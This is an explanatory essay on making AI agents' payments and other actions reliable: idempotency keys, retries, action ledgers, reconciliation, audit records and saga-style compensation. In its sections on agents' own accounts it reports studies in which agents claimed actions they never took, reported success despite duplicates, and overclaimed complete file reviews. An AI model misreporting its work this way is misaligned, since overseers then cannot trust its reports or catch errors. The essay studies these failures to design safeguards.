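An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment only if every attempt carries the same key. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* identifies key generation as the step where most teams go wrong. If the software makes a new timestamp or random string at each retry, the retry becomes a new request. Stripe recommends random keys, but the software has to save the key with the operation and supply it to every attempt, including attempts after a restart. AWS prefers to compute the key from the workflow's identifier, the task type and the request's content, so that a restarted program produces the same key.

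Computing the key from the whole request is risky when a language model writes the request. If the model puts "Invoice 2207" in the payment reference the first time and "Payment for invoice 2207" the second time, the keys differ. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, propose that each tool's description list the input fields that make up the key. For the invoice, these could be the supplier and the invoice number. The supplier and the amount would not be enough, because next month's invoice for the same 12,400 euros would look like a repeat and go unpaid.

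Liu and colleagues tested whether models choose the right key when given two. They gave each model a timed-out request, its original key and an explanation that reusing this key was safe, then added an invalid key to some prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reused the original key in all 40 decisions when the prompt contained no other key, and in 39 of 40 when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string". When the label was "Candidate recovery key", it reused the original in 10 of 40 decisions, retried with the invalid key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. Retrying with an invalid key produces a duplicate if the original request has already taken effect or is still on its way, which are two of the three situations that fit the evidence.

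Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The tasks were software chores such as creating an issue, and the models ran with reasoning turned off, so the error rates may not carry over to payments. But a few words in a label caused Luna's mistakes, which is a good reason to have ordinary software attach the key.

Even a well-made idempotency key cannot by itself prevent a duplicate payment if a retry can use a different key. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for checking actions that agents propose, gives a worked example, not a measured result, in which an agent tries to charge a hotel deposit again by changing only the key meant for the payment provider. The system rejects the charge or sends it for reconciliation because it also ties the payment to the obligation, in this case the deposit for one booking.

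*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined ACP, a protocol agents use to complete purchases. ACP's ordinary web interface requires an idempotency key for any operation that changes a checkout. Its version for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes the key optional. In the paper's formal model, replaying a request without a key can repeat both the payment and the order. The proposed fix makes the key mandatory and binds it to the caller, the checkout session and the content of the request.

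### Two proofs about a missing reply

An agent without a key can check whether the payment exists before it tries again. Li proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that this approach cannot be safe in every case if the original request may arrive arbitrarily late.

Suppose the agent sends the 12,400-euro invoice payment at 14:32:00 and stops waiting for a reply at 14:32:30. It checks the bank's list of payments at 14:33 and again at 14:35, finds nothing either time, and sends a second order. If the first order was lost, the supplier receives the correct amount. If the first order was stuck in a queue and reaches the bank at 14:40, the supplier receives 24,800 euros.

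Up to 14:35 these two cases look the same to the agent, so any rule based only on what it has seen will make it do the same thing in both. Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because the first order could be delayed even longer. If the agent resends at 14:45 and the first order arrives at 14:50, the invoice is paid twice. If the agent never resends, the invoice stays unpaid whenever the first order was lost. So no rule based on checking alone can guarantee exactly one payment.

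The proof allows one exception. If the agent knows that an order can stay in transit for at most Δ, and that a payment appears in the list at most ℓ after it executes, the agent can wait until Δ + ℓ after sending the order and then trust the list. Δ must cover delays at intermediaries as well as at the bank. If the bank rejected every order more than ten minutes old and updated its list within one minute, a check at 14:43 would be conclusive.

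Li's second result is that reusing the original key gives exactly one payment in every case. Suppose the order sent at 14:32:00 carries a key and the agent sends it again at 14:32:40 with the same key, without checking anything:

- If the first order was lost, the bank executes the second.
- If the bank had already paid at 14:32:05, it returns the saved confirmation.
- If the first order arrives at 14:40, the bank finds that it has already executed a payment under that key and moves no more money.
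- If the network delivers one order twice, both copies carry the same key, so the bank pays once.
- If the bank had executed only part of a batch, it resumes with the payments still missing.

The agent doesn't need to know which case it is in. The proof assumes that the bank checks the key and records the payment in a single step, so that two copies arriving together can't both pass. It also assumes that the first request carried the key, since a key added at 14:32:40 doesn't protect an order sent without one. Finally, the bank must keep the key until no delayed order or retry can still arrive. An order that arrives after the bank has deleted its key could pay the supplier a second time.

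Liu and colleagues combine both results in a test for whether a retry is justified:

retry justified = *K* ∨ (in every possible case: *ended* ∧ *no effect*)

*K* means that a valid key protects the retry. Without a key, the agent needs evidence that the original request has ended and changed nothing, and this evidence must rule out every other explanation for what the agent has seen. A firm rejection from the bank can meet this standard, but an empty list of payments does not. A benchmark that checks only the final balance would count a retry as a good decision even if it met neither condition and succeeded by luck.

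### What agents did when replies went missing

Li tested these ideas in LIMBO, a simulated workplace with six services: billing, email, support tickets, social media posts, a database and software deployment. LIMBO produces twelve kinds of fault and keeps a hidden record of every change, which Li used to grade each episode. The models ran in a minimal program and in three commercial or open ones: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

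The table shows how often selected models duplicated an action when the interfaces worked as supplied.

| Model | A lookup could settle it | Request still in transit | Request delivered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

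The table partly supports the view that better models will solve the problem. GPT-4.1, the oldest of these models, duplicated 83% of actions that a simple lookup would have shown to be complete, while GPT-6 Astra duplicated none. Astra also did better than the others on requests still in transit, duplicating 25%, compared with 56% for the frontier models together, but that estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 13% to 42%.

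Better models can't get information the interface doesn't provide, so they improve here mainly by not guessing. In one published trace, Astra asked an operator for help when it couldn't find its post, while Opus 5.5, in the same situation, checked once and posted again. Agents that never repeated a request still in transit produced exactly one effect in all but 1% of 84 episodes. When an agent doesn't guess, someone else has to find the answer. Li's simulated operator, when available, always gave the right one.

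When requests were delivered twice, the agents saw no error and had nothing to decline. In these cases, the frontier models together duplicated 74% of actions. Only an idempotency key attached to the request in advance would have helped.

When a lookup could settle the outcome, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the variation in duplicate actions that Li could explain. When it couldn't, the model accounted for 8% and the tool's interface for 81%. The program around the model made little difference. Agents duplicated 26% of actions with the minimal program and between 27% and 30% with the three others, using the same models.

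Li then added an optional key to every action that could produce a duplicate and changed nothing else. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. For requests in transit it fell from 61% to 9%, and for double deliveries from 74% to 7%. Agents retried requests in transit with the original key 432 times and caused no duplicates. They also retried 56 requests whose first attempt had no key, and 68% of those became duplicates. In two more cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the action happened twice.

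These results don't apply directly to payments. LIMBO's card-charging tool accepted keys from the start, as did one of the social networks. When the original request had taken effect or was about to, frontier models duplicated only 1.5% of actions with a key option. The 56% and 74% therefore come largely from posts, tickets, emails and deployments, and would greatly overstate the risk of charging a card twice through a processor such as Stripe. They are a better guide to the risk with a bank interface that has no keys.

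Every task in Li's study ended with an instruction to do each thing exactly once, which kept the duplicate rates down. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% where a lookup could show whether the request had gone through, and from 58% to 71% where the request was still in transit. The agents' reports were little help in finding the duplicates. In 80% of the episodes that contained one, the agent reported success and listed no uncertain operations.

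### Checking before retrying

An operator can also let software, rather than the model, decide whether to retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a software layer between the model and its tools that sends each action with a key. If the reply is ambiguous, the layer pauses and checks whether the intended result now exists. If it does, the layer reports success. If the check is inconclusive, the layer waits and checks again. It resends the action, with the same key, only if the result is missing.

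The layer was tested with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite in 300 runs on two simulated tasks, activating a customer account and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, it cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%.

The comparison favours the layer, because the prompt for the ordinary agent told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The paper also calls the reduction in duplicates significant in every setting, but its figures reach the usual 5% threshold in only four of six. Some duplicates remained even with the layer, so either the simulated tools didn't always recognise repeated keys or some repeated actions carried new ones.

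The key combines the agent, the action, the content and a block of time, so a retry can get a different key from the first attempt. With one-hour blocks, this would happen if an agent tried at 14:59:50 and called the tool afresh at 15:00:20. The layer reuses the existing key for its own retries, but a restarted agent might not.

A separate experiment compared the full layer with a version that checked but never retried. The check-only version succeeded in about 80% of runs and caused duplicates in 20%, while the full layer succeeded in 72% and caused duplicates in 28%. Mansoor and colleagues treat the two as comparable and conclude that most of the benefit comes from checking.

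Li tried a similar check with newer models and found that it made little difference. The share of faulted episodes that ended with every action done exactly once went from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol and stayed at 77% for Opus 5.5, since these models already check before they retry. For MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a weaker Microsoft model, the share rose from 59% to 62%. It rose to 76% when the model had a fuller guard that also attached keys where possible, waited for slow lists to update and blocked repeats it couldn't verify.

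The same guard raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate for requests in transit from 50% to 71%. The guard told the model that it would verify before any retry, but it couldn't detect requests in transit either. After that message, the model asked the operator for help in 3% of these episodes, down from 12%. Li advises attaching keys silently, or telling the model that the outcome is unknown without promising to resolve it.

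Retries that happen before the model sees an error are even more harmful. Many software libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout. When Li simulated this with up to three retries and no keys, the share of faulted episodes in which every action was done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A company that adds a checking layer should therefore make sure that no library beneath it resends payments without a key.

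### When the bank accepts no key

If the bank offers no idempotency keys, waiting works well only when the delay is short and known. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, the request took effect exactly once in 43% of Li's episodes with a 60-second wait before checking, and in 99% with a 120-second wait. When the agents judged the time themselves, all 123 that waited at least a minute before resending a late request caused a duplicate, nearly always because they allowed for the delay in the list but not for the time the request spent in transit.

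Li also drew delays from a range of 40 seconds to two hours, with a median of six minutes. Waiting five minutes worked in 67% of episodes. Waiting an hour worked in 84% and took an average of 50 simulated minutes per episode. Keys attached by software worked in 94% and took a minute and a half. The figures depend on the range of delays Li chose, but a longer tail would make any fixed wait less reliable.

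A slow or incomplete list of payments may be worse than none. Agents duplicated 13% of actions they could not look up, but 31% of those whose list updated with a delay. Frontier models asked the operator for help in 87% of episodes when they had no list, but usually trusted a list when they had one. For an invoice payment with no key and no known limit on its delay, the agent's software should mark the payment as unknown and block a second one, even if the list is empty, until a person or the bank has established what happened to the first. The supplier may then be paid late, but that usually costs less to correct than a duplicate payment of 12,400 euros.

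## Working out what happened after a failure

After a failure, a company can find out whether a payment went through only if a record of it survived and someone checks that record. In February 2026, an experimental trading agent named Lobstar Wilde gave away all its holdings of a cryptocurrency token because it reconstructed its state from the wrong records. Its developer, Nik Pash, describes the loss in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, posted under the name pashpashpash.

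Pash had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to people who begged for money online. Then its session crashed because the name of one tool call exceeded the model provider's limit of 200 characters. The faulty message stayed in the conversation, so the provider rejected every later request, and Pash had to start a new session.

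The files on disk survived, including the agent's description of its personality, its long-term notes and its daily notes. The new session started without the old conversation, which held every tool call and every balance the agent had checked. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, normally prompts the model to save important facts before shortening a long conversation, but the crash came first. The agent read its old transcripts and picked up its habit of tipping beggars, but it did not rebuild its wallet's history. Its notes did not mention the 52 million tokens.

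A user then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, for his uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of the token, looked at its balance, took all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them. The amount it should have sent was:

tokens bought = balance after the purchase − balance before the purchase

Checking the balance before the purchase as well as after, or reading the amount from the purchase's blockchain entry, would have prevented the loss. Neither check depends on what the agent remembers. A cap on transfers would also have helped, since the agent sent roughly a thousand times more tokens than $300 could buy.

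Reports differ on what the tokens were worth. Pash gives about $450,000 and ForkLog about $250,000. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) both give $441,000. According to the Ukrainian site ITC.ua, they were worth about $250,000 when the agent sent them and $442,000 after the story pushed up the price. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for about $40,000, so the wallet could not have raised any of the higher sums by selling at once.

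### Why the agent's own account is not evidence

Lobstar Wilde relied on its old messages to work out what it had been doing. Such messages can be wrong even when nothing has crashed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed conversations from a benchmark of simulated customer service. In 616 of them (36%), the agent claimed to have completed an action it had not carried out. In one, an airline agent announced a $686 refund that did not exist in the database.

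These false claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that independent checks may suppress false claims, though the three sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

Using a second model to judge the transcript helped little. Advani tested five models with several kinds of instructions, and none scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to mark a task as finished when the agent's closing message sounded confident. The five models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models might do better.

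Newer agents still misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs and did not mention the gap in another 213, so 80% of the incomplete reviews were reported misleadingly. Reviewing files differs from paying invoices, and a model classified the reports, but a log of the agent's tool calls was enough to prove each claim of a complete review false.

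Sometimes the final message does not come from the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 25 of 58 runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter stopped the agent and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

A payment system should therefore keep its records in ordinary software. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a strict version, in which fixed code copies facts into a ledger only from successful lookups. It copies nothing from the model's summaries, or even from the reply to an action that changes something, so the agent has to look up the new state afterwards. In the invoice example, a reply of "accepted" would not change the recorded balance until a new lookup at the bank confirmed the change.

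### How software writes an action ledger

Databases solved a similar problem long ago with write-ahead logging. As *LogAct* (2026) explains, a database writes a description of each change to a log before changing the data. If the machine crashes, the log shows which changes were under way. The same method works for an agent, except that the company cannot use its log to undo or repeat changes to the bank's books, as a database can with its own data. The log only shows which payments the company needs to check.

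For each payment, the software should save the intent before it does anything else. For the invoice, this entry would hold the invoice number, the supplier's account number, the amount of 12,400 euros, the idempotency key and a reference to the finance manager's approval. Immediately before sending, the software saves a second entry, the dispatch. When the bank replies, the software saves the result before passing it to the model. After a crash, the last entry determines what happens next:

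| Last entry for the payment | What the company knows | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | This software did not send the payment | Nothing to check |
| Intent | This software did not send the payment, if the old process has stopped | Cancel the entry; the agent may start again |
| Dispatch | The bank may or may not have received the order | Mark the outcome as unknown and check with the bank |
| Result | What the bank replied | Compare the reply with the bank's books |

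In the invoice case, the second row holds only if the company first makes sure that the old process has stopped. *PACE* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do with their tools, treats a missing dispatch entry as proof that nothing was sent. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, does not accept a similar record as proof, because a process that is still running could send the request a moment later.

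A ledger that doesn't separately record when a call is dispatched creates more work after a crash. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes software that logs a call before the tool starts. After a crash, the software gives the model a placeholder result with a warning to check before repeating the call. A call that never started gets the same warning, so someone may have to ask the bank about an order that was never sent.

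Software that moves money also has to wait until the disk has confirmed the ledger entry before it sends the payment. In the tests behind *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, an entry counted as written once the program had handed it to the operating system, which may hold it in memory before writing it to disk. A power cut could then erase the entry for a payment that the bank had already received.

### Reconstructing the invoice payment

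A company can rebuild a correct record after a failure in seven steps:

1. Freeze new actions.
2. Read the action ledger.
3. Query the outside system.
4. Classify each action as done, not done or unknown.
5. Correct the books.
6. Restore permissions.
7. Resume the agent or hand the case to a person.

Suppose the agent sends the 12,400-euro payment at 14:32:00 from an account holding 40,000 euros, and its software crashes ten seconds later. The company freezes new payments before it restarts anything, because a running process could make further changes while someone is working out what happened. Restarting or stopping the agent may not stop everything it started. In tests reported in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a tool's command ended with the main program in all three crashes, but kept running after a user pressed Stop and after a timeout. The freeze therefore has to cover tools, queued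 retries and any other copy of the agent, though it cannot recall an order already sent to the bank.

The ledger contains an intent and a dispatch for the invoice but no result. Recovery software then looks for the payment at the bank, using the payment's reference, the amount and the supplier's account number. *KedgeFlow* changes an action from unknown to completed only when the outside system returns a matching record.

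If the payment is missing from the bank's list, it may still be in transit. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system that controls agents' access to tools, never treats a timeout, a missing reply or a dead process as evidence that an action did not happen. If the bank accepts idempotency keys, the software can resend the order with its original key instead of waiting.

Many tools may offer no way to look up the outcome of a call, and an agent cannot tell from the standard labels which ones do. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools that use the MCP standard. MCP has four optional labels, which cover properties such as whether a tool only reads data or can be called repeatedly without further effect. None of them indicates how to check whether an earlier call took effect. The operator has to establish how to do this for each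 payment tool before the agent uses it.

After the bank answers or fails to answer, the software classifies the payment. "Unknown" means the company doesn't know whether the bank executed the order. Trofimov and Novikov identify three mistakes that software can make at this point. It can pay again and risk a duplicate, mark the invoice as paid when the supplier may have received nothing, or ask for a refund, which may take 12,400 euros from a supplier that never received the money. Waiting, checking again and asking a person are safe because they move no money.

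A refund can be safe even if the company doesn't know whether the original payment went through, as long as the system that issues refunds first checks that the payment exists and sends nothing if it doesn't. Without that check, the company is guessing, even if the refund turns out to be correct.

The software can now correct the books. If the bank executed the payment, the software closes the invoice and records 27,600 euros in the account. If the bank rejected it, the invoice stays open and the account still holds 40,000 euros. If the outcome is unknown, the invoice stays open but blocked, and the software should treat only 27,600 euros as available. *Agent libOS* similarly deducts the full reserved amount from an agent's budget of computing resources when it can't measure what an interrupted action used.

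The model also needs the corrected facts. Wang and colleagues had a model annotate 95 failed agent runs and found a retry, a new plan or some other response in 34 of them. None of these responses fully removed the original error. The agent usually changed its next action but still relied on the false premise that had led to the failure. In 68 of the 95 runs, information that contradicted the error was available before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those. The runs were mostly question-answering tasks and no person has checked the annotations, so the rates may not apply to payments. The findings are still a reason to replace the old balance in the model's context instead of adding the new one below it.

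The software deals with permissions after the books because whether an approval has been used depends on what happened to the payment. *Agent libOS* gives back a one-time permission only if it can certify that the action never started. Under that rule, the finance manager's approval for 12,400 euros would be available again if the crash came before the payment was sent. It would count as used if the bank had executed the payment or if the outcome were unknown. Even if the bank had rejected the payment, the manager would have to approve it again, which takes a minute and prevents one approval from covering two orders.

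The agent can resume when the software has classified every interrupted action and the ledger agrees with the bank's balance. If the software still can't tell whether the invoice was paid, the company could let the agent pay other suppliers from the 27,600 euros while a person calls the bank. That person needs the ledger entries, the bank's replies and the time of each lookup, because a note from the agent that the payment "may have failed" would not be enough.

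### How much ledgers and reconciliation help

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured what each part of such a system contributes. The test software carried out three kinds of action in a small database: adding an alert, creating or updating a support ticket, and moving a case from one status to another. A separate record in the database counted what really happened. Xu injected ten classes of fault:

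- an invalid or outdated authorisation
- a crash after the software had reserved the action
- a crash just before the action took effect
- a lost or delayed reply
- a crash after the action took effect but before the ledger recorded it as complete
- a failure to write the evidence of an action
- a failure to complete the ledger entry
- a pause or a forced stop
- a repeated request
- tampering with the evidence

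Xu compared four versions of the software. The simplest let actions through even if their authorisation was invalid. The second blocked them, and the third also kept a permanent log of authorisations. The full version added an action ledger, idempotency keys, reconciliation after a crash and evidence sealed so that later changes could be detected. Xu then removed the ledger functions, reconciliation or sealing from the full version, one group at a time. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

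The counts below are the same on both platforms. The denominators differ because each measure applies only to certain faults.

| Version | Repeated effects | Effects with no completed ledger entry | Outcomes left ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Full version | 0 of 200 | 0 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Full version without the ledger functions | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
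| Full version without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The last row explains the paper's title. Without reconciliation, the software never repeated an action, but whenever it crashed after an action had taken effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened. In the invoice example, the supplier would have received 12,400 euros once, but the company would not know whether to close the invoice or how much money it had left.

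Xu calls an effect orphaned if it happened but the ledger contains no final entry for it. Without the ledger functions, 170 out of 170 effects were orphaned, but this result adds little because a version that cannot complete ledger entries will orphan every effect almost by definition. The recovery rate is more informative. The full version reached the correct final state without help in 300 of 300 trials, compared with 200 of 300 without the ledger functions. Xu removed four of these functions together, so the experiment can't show which of them made the difference.

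In the original trials, Xu could not verify that the faults involving lost or delayed replies had occurred as planned. After seeing the first results, Xu designed a supplementary test that filled this gap. The simpler versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials and the full version in none. Without reconciliation, the outcome again stayed ambiguous in every trial that Xu could observe.

All 66 repeats involved alerts or tickets. The database rejected repeated requests to change a case's status because the case was no longer in the required starting status. A bank doesn't normally check whether an invoice is still open, but a company's own payment software could refuse to send a payment order for any invoice that isn't.

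### What the protection costs

The full version ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest version. It completed 3.0 actions a second on Windows, compared with 20.6, and 41.9 on Linux, compared with 318.8. Blocking invalid authorisations had no measurable effect on speed, while keeping permanent logs roughly halved it even without the other safeguards. Each action also needed about 10 kilobytes of extra storage.

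This delay matters little to a company that pays invoices. Even three actions a second is 10,800 an hour, and the full version added only about 0.09 seconds to the median action on Windows. The difference was larger for the slowest actions, about 1.3 seconds at the 95th percentile. An agent that trades on short-lived prices might lose money from such a delay, so its operator has a harder choice. Xu used an external USB drive on Windows and did not measure each safeguard's share of the delay, so an operator would have to repeat the measurement on its own system.

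Failures of the evidence store were a bigger problem. The full version carried out an action, then tried to save the evidence, and marked the action as complete only after the save succeeded. When Xu made these saves fail, 75 of 100 actions on each platform stayed unresolved. In 25 comparisons, the simplest version finished correctly, while the full version carried out the action exactly once but never recorded it as complete.

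A full disk could therefore leave a company with a growing number of payments that the bank has executed but the company's software won't confirm. The alternative is to mark payments as complete without evidence, which makes later disputes harder to settle. Xu leaves this choice to the operator. For payments, a reasonable policy would be to stop sending new orders as soon as the evidence store fails and reconcile the few already sent. The software could also test the store before each payment, although the store might still fail a moment later.

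Xu's study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its data and code are not public. The 7,513 trials on each platform reuse 24 constructed cases and 96 saved model responses, which contain only 42 distinct proposed actions. The two platforms ran the same software on the same inputs, so their agreement is not an independent replication. Xu also counted cases instead of trials for the supplementary test. The full version did better in eight of twelve cases and tied in four, which gives a p-value of about 0.008, or about 0.10 after a correction for 13 comparisons. The corrected result would not be significant at the usual 5% threshold.

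The study did not involve a bank, payment processor or trading venue. Its test database honoured idempotency keys and ran under the researcher's control, whereas a bank's list of payments may lag or be unavailable. The study supports using a ledger and reconciliation as separate safeguards, but its perfect scores do not show how often a payment agent would recover.

### Records an auditor needs

An auditor may have to establish both whether an agent paid an invoice and why. A log can list every action and still not help explain the payment. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. The auditor can tell that the agent looked something up, but not what it learned.

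To replay the decision to pay the invoice, an auditor would need:

- the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's account number exactly as the agent received them
- the instructions, payment limits and approval that applied at that moment
- the versions of the model, the tools and the software around them
- the payment request with its key, and every reply from the bank
- the lookups, classifications and corrections that followed the crash

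If several agents took part, the record also has to show which agent gave the order and what authority it passed on. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, includes this information in every entry. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds any alternatives the system considered and rejected, if the software recorded them at the time.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the model's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to log it, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and some providers' contracts may forbid storing it. Reasoning may help an investigator find where a decision went wrong, but it is less important than the exact inputs and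 the bank's replies. A company does not need the reasoning to establish that it paid 12,400 euros to the right account under a valid approval.

Replay means running or evaluating the decision again with the recorded inputs. Asking the model afterwards why it paid the invoice is different, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, because the model may invent a reason. The inputs also have to stay fixed. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes between giving an agent the saved replies from its tools and letting it call the live tools again. If the supplier has changed its account number since the payment, a live lookup will return the new number, so the test will show what the agent would do today. Even with fixed inputs, the agent may reach the same decision through different tool calls, so the auditor should compare the steps as well as the result.

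How a company organises these records also matters. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 records of agents that develop trading strategies. A model acting as auditor received the files in one of three forms. When the files were sorted by stage and linked to each other, it found all the requested evidence, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. It found 43.2% of the evidence when the same files were unsorted and 27.6% when it had only the final files, and no decisions could be replayed in either case. The model had the same number of lookups each time, so the difference came from the records, though a human auditor might manage better with unsorted files.

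The auditor must also be able to trust that nobody has changed the records. In Xu's study, the version with sealed evidence detected all 89 verified cases of tampering and raised no false alarms in 1,000 normal trials, while the version without sealing detected none of the tampering. Sealing fails if the person who alters the records also controls the secret key, so a company should keep that key away from the payment system's administrators.

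A record can have legitimate gaps, because a company may withhold customer data from an auditor or delete it when the law requires. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends marking these gaps so that an auditor can tell evidence the company withheld from evidence it never collected. The record should also include the version of its log format. Otherwise, an empty approval field could mean either that nobody approved the payment or that the older software had no such field.

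## Undoing completed steps

Once reconciliation has shown which steps of a failed task took effect, the company may have to undo some of them. A single refund undoes a duplicate payment, but a longer task is harder to undo. Suppose an agent buys dollars with euros, pays an American supplier and then tries to book a truck to collect the goods. If no truck is available, the company has paid for goods it can't collect. To get its euros back, it has to recover the dollars from the supplier and then sell them.

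The standard method for such cases comes from databases, where a long transaction delays shorter ones because it holds on to resources until it ends. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, which they called a saga. Each step takes effect at once and has a compensating transaction that offsets it. The system either completes every step or runs compensating transactions for the steps it has already carried out. If *T* stands for a step and *C* for its compensation, a saga of five steps that fails after the third runs like this:

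*T*1, *T*2, *T*3, *C*3, *C*2, *C*1

The order is reversed because later steps often depend on earlier ones. The company can't sell its dollars until the supplier has returned them.

A saga gives less protection than an ordinary database transaction, which hides its changes until all of them are final. Other people and programs can act on each step of a saga as soon as it finishes, so the supplier can spend the dollars before the agent detects that there is no truck.

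### A transfer between two banks

Cloudflare Workflows, a service that runs multi-step programs and saves the result of each step, lets developers attach a compensating action to a step. Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau, in *How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows*, illustrate this with a program that debits an account at Bank A, credits an account at Bank B and emails both owners. Suppose transfer 881 is for 5,000 euros, and both payments succeed but the email step fails for good. The program then makes these requests:

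| Request | Idempotency key |
|---|---|
| Debit 5,000 euros at Bank A | 881:debit-account-a |
| Credit 5,000 euros at Bank B | 881:credit-account-b |
| Email both owners (fails) | None |
| Debit 5,000 euros at Bank B | 881:rollback-credit-account-b |
| Credit 5,000 euros at Bank A | 881:rollback-debit-account-a |

Each compensation needs its own key because the bank has already processed the original payment's key. If the refund at Bank A carried the same key as the debit, the bank could treat it as a repeat, return the saved confirmation and move no money. The software would then record a refund that never happened. A bank that compares the details of the two requests would reject the refund instead. Without any key, the bank could pay a retried refund twice, giving the sender 10,000 euros.

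A failed step may also need compensation, because a payment provider can take the money before the step fails. Cloudflare therefore runs the compensation for the failed step as well and passes it the step's saved result, if there is one.

The example code doesn't fully solve this problem. Its compensation for the credit does nothing if there is no saved result, so if Bank B credited the account but its reply never arrived, the program would refund the sender and let the recipient keep the money. Its compensation for the debit refunds the sender without checking for a saved result, so if Bank A refused the debit and the program then failed, the sender would receive 5,000 euros that had never left the account. The code is meant to explain a programming feature, and retries with the original key would settle many unclear outcomes before any compensation ran. A company that adapts it for real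 payments should still look up each payment at the bank before compensating for it.

The company also has to decide which failures justify undoing completed steps. Reversing two successful payments because an email failed would usually be a mistake. Cloudflare starts compensating only when the whole program is about to fail, so a developer can catch the email error and keep the transfer.

A compensation can also fail. In one of Cloudflare's sample settings, the service retries it up to ten times, starting after 30 seconds and waiting longer each time. If the wait doubles each time, all ten retries take about eight and a half hours. If the compensation still fails, the service skips the remaining compensations and marks the program as failed.

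Stopping is sensible for the bank transfer, because if the recipient has spent the money and Bank B can't take it back, refunding the sender would leave the company 5,000 euros short. But if the agent had paid five unrelated suppliers, one supplier's refusal to return the money would stop the software from asking the others. The hand-written version that Kavitha and colleagues show for comparison alerts staff and continues with the next compensation, which would work better in the supplier case.

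### What compensation cannot restore

Even a successful compensation can leave the company worse off. If the agent converts 12,400 euros into dollars and back, and the bank keeps 0.5% each time, the company loses about 124 euros even if the exchange rate hasn't moved. If the rate has moved, the company may lose more or may gain. A hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and a supplier's bank may charge for returning a transfer.

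Messages are harder to compensate for than payments. The agent can send a second email correcting the first, but the supplier may already have read the first and shipped the goods.

The chance of a complete recovery falls as the chain gets longer. If each of *n* compensations succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, they all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. With a 99% success rate, five in a row succeed about 95% of the time:

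0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

If each compensation succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, about 49 out of 1,000 failed tasks with five steps to undo would still have at least one step in place. To recover fully from 99% of such failures, each compensation would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time. Real failures are rarely independent, since an outage at one bank can block every refund through it. At the same success rate per refund, these shared failures would affect fewer tasks but tend to leave more payments outstanding in each.

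### Who decides what to undo

A programmer who writes a fixed sequence of steps can also write the compensation for each step in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a person or program has to work out afterwards which compensations apply. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper that argued for designing agents around this problem. It proposed letting users check an agent's actions after it carries them out and undo those they don't want, while limiting the damage an action can do in the meantime.

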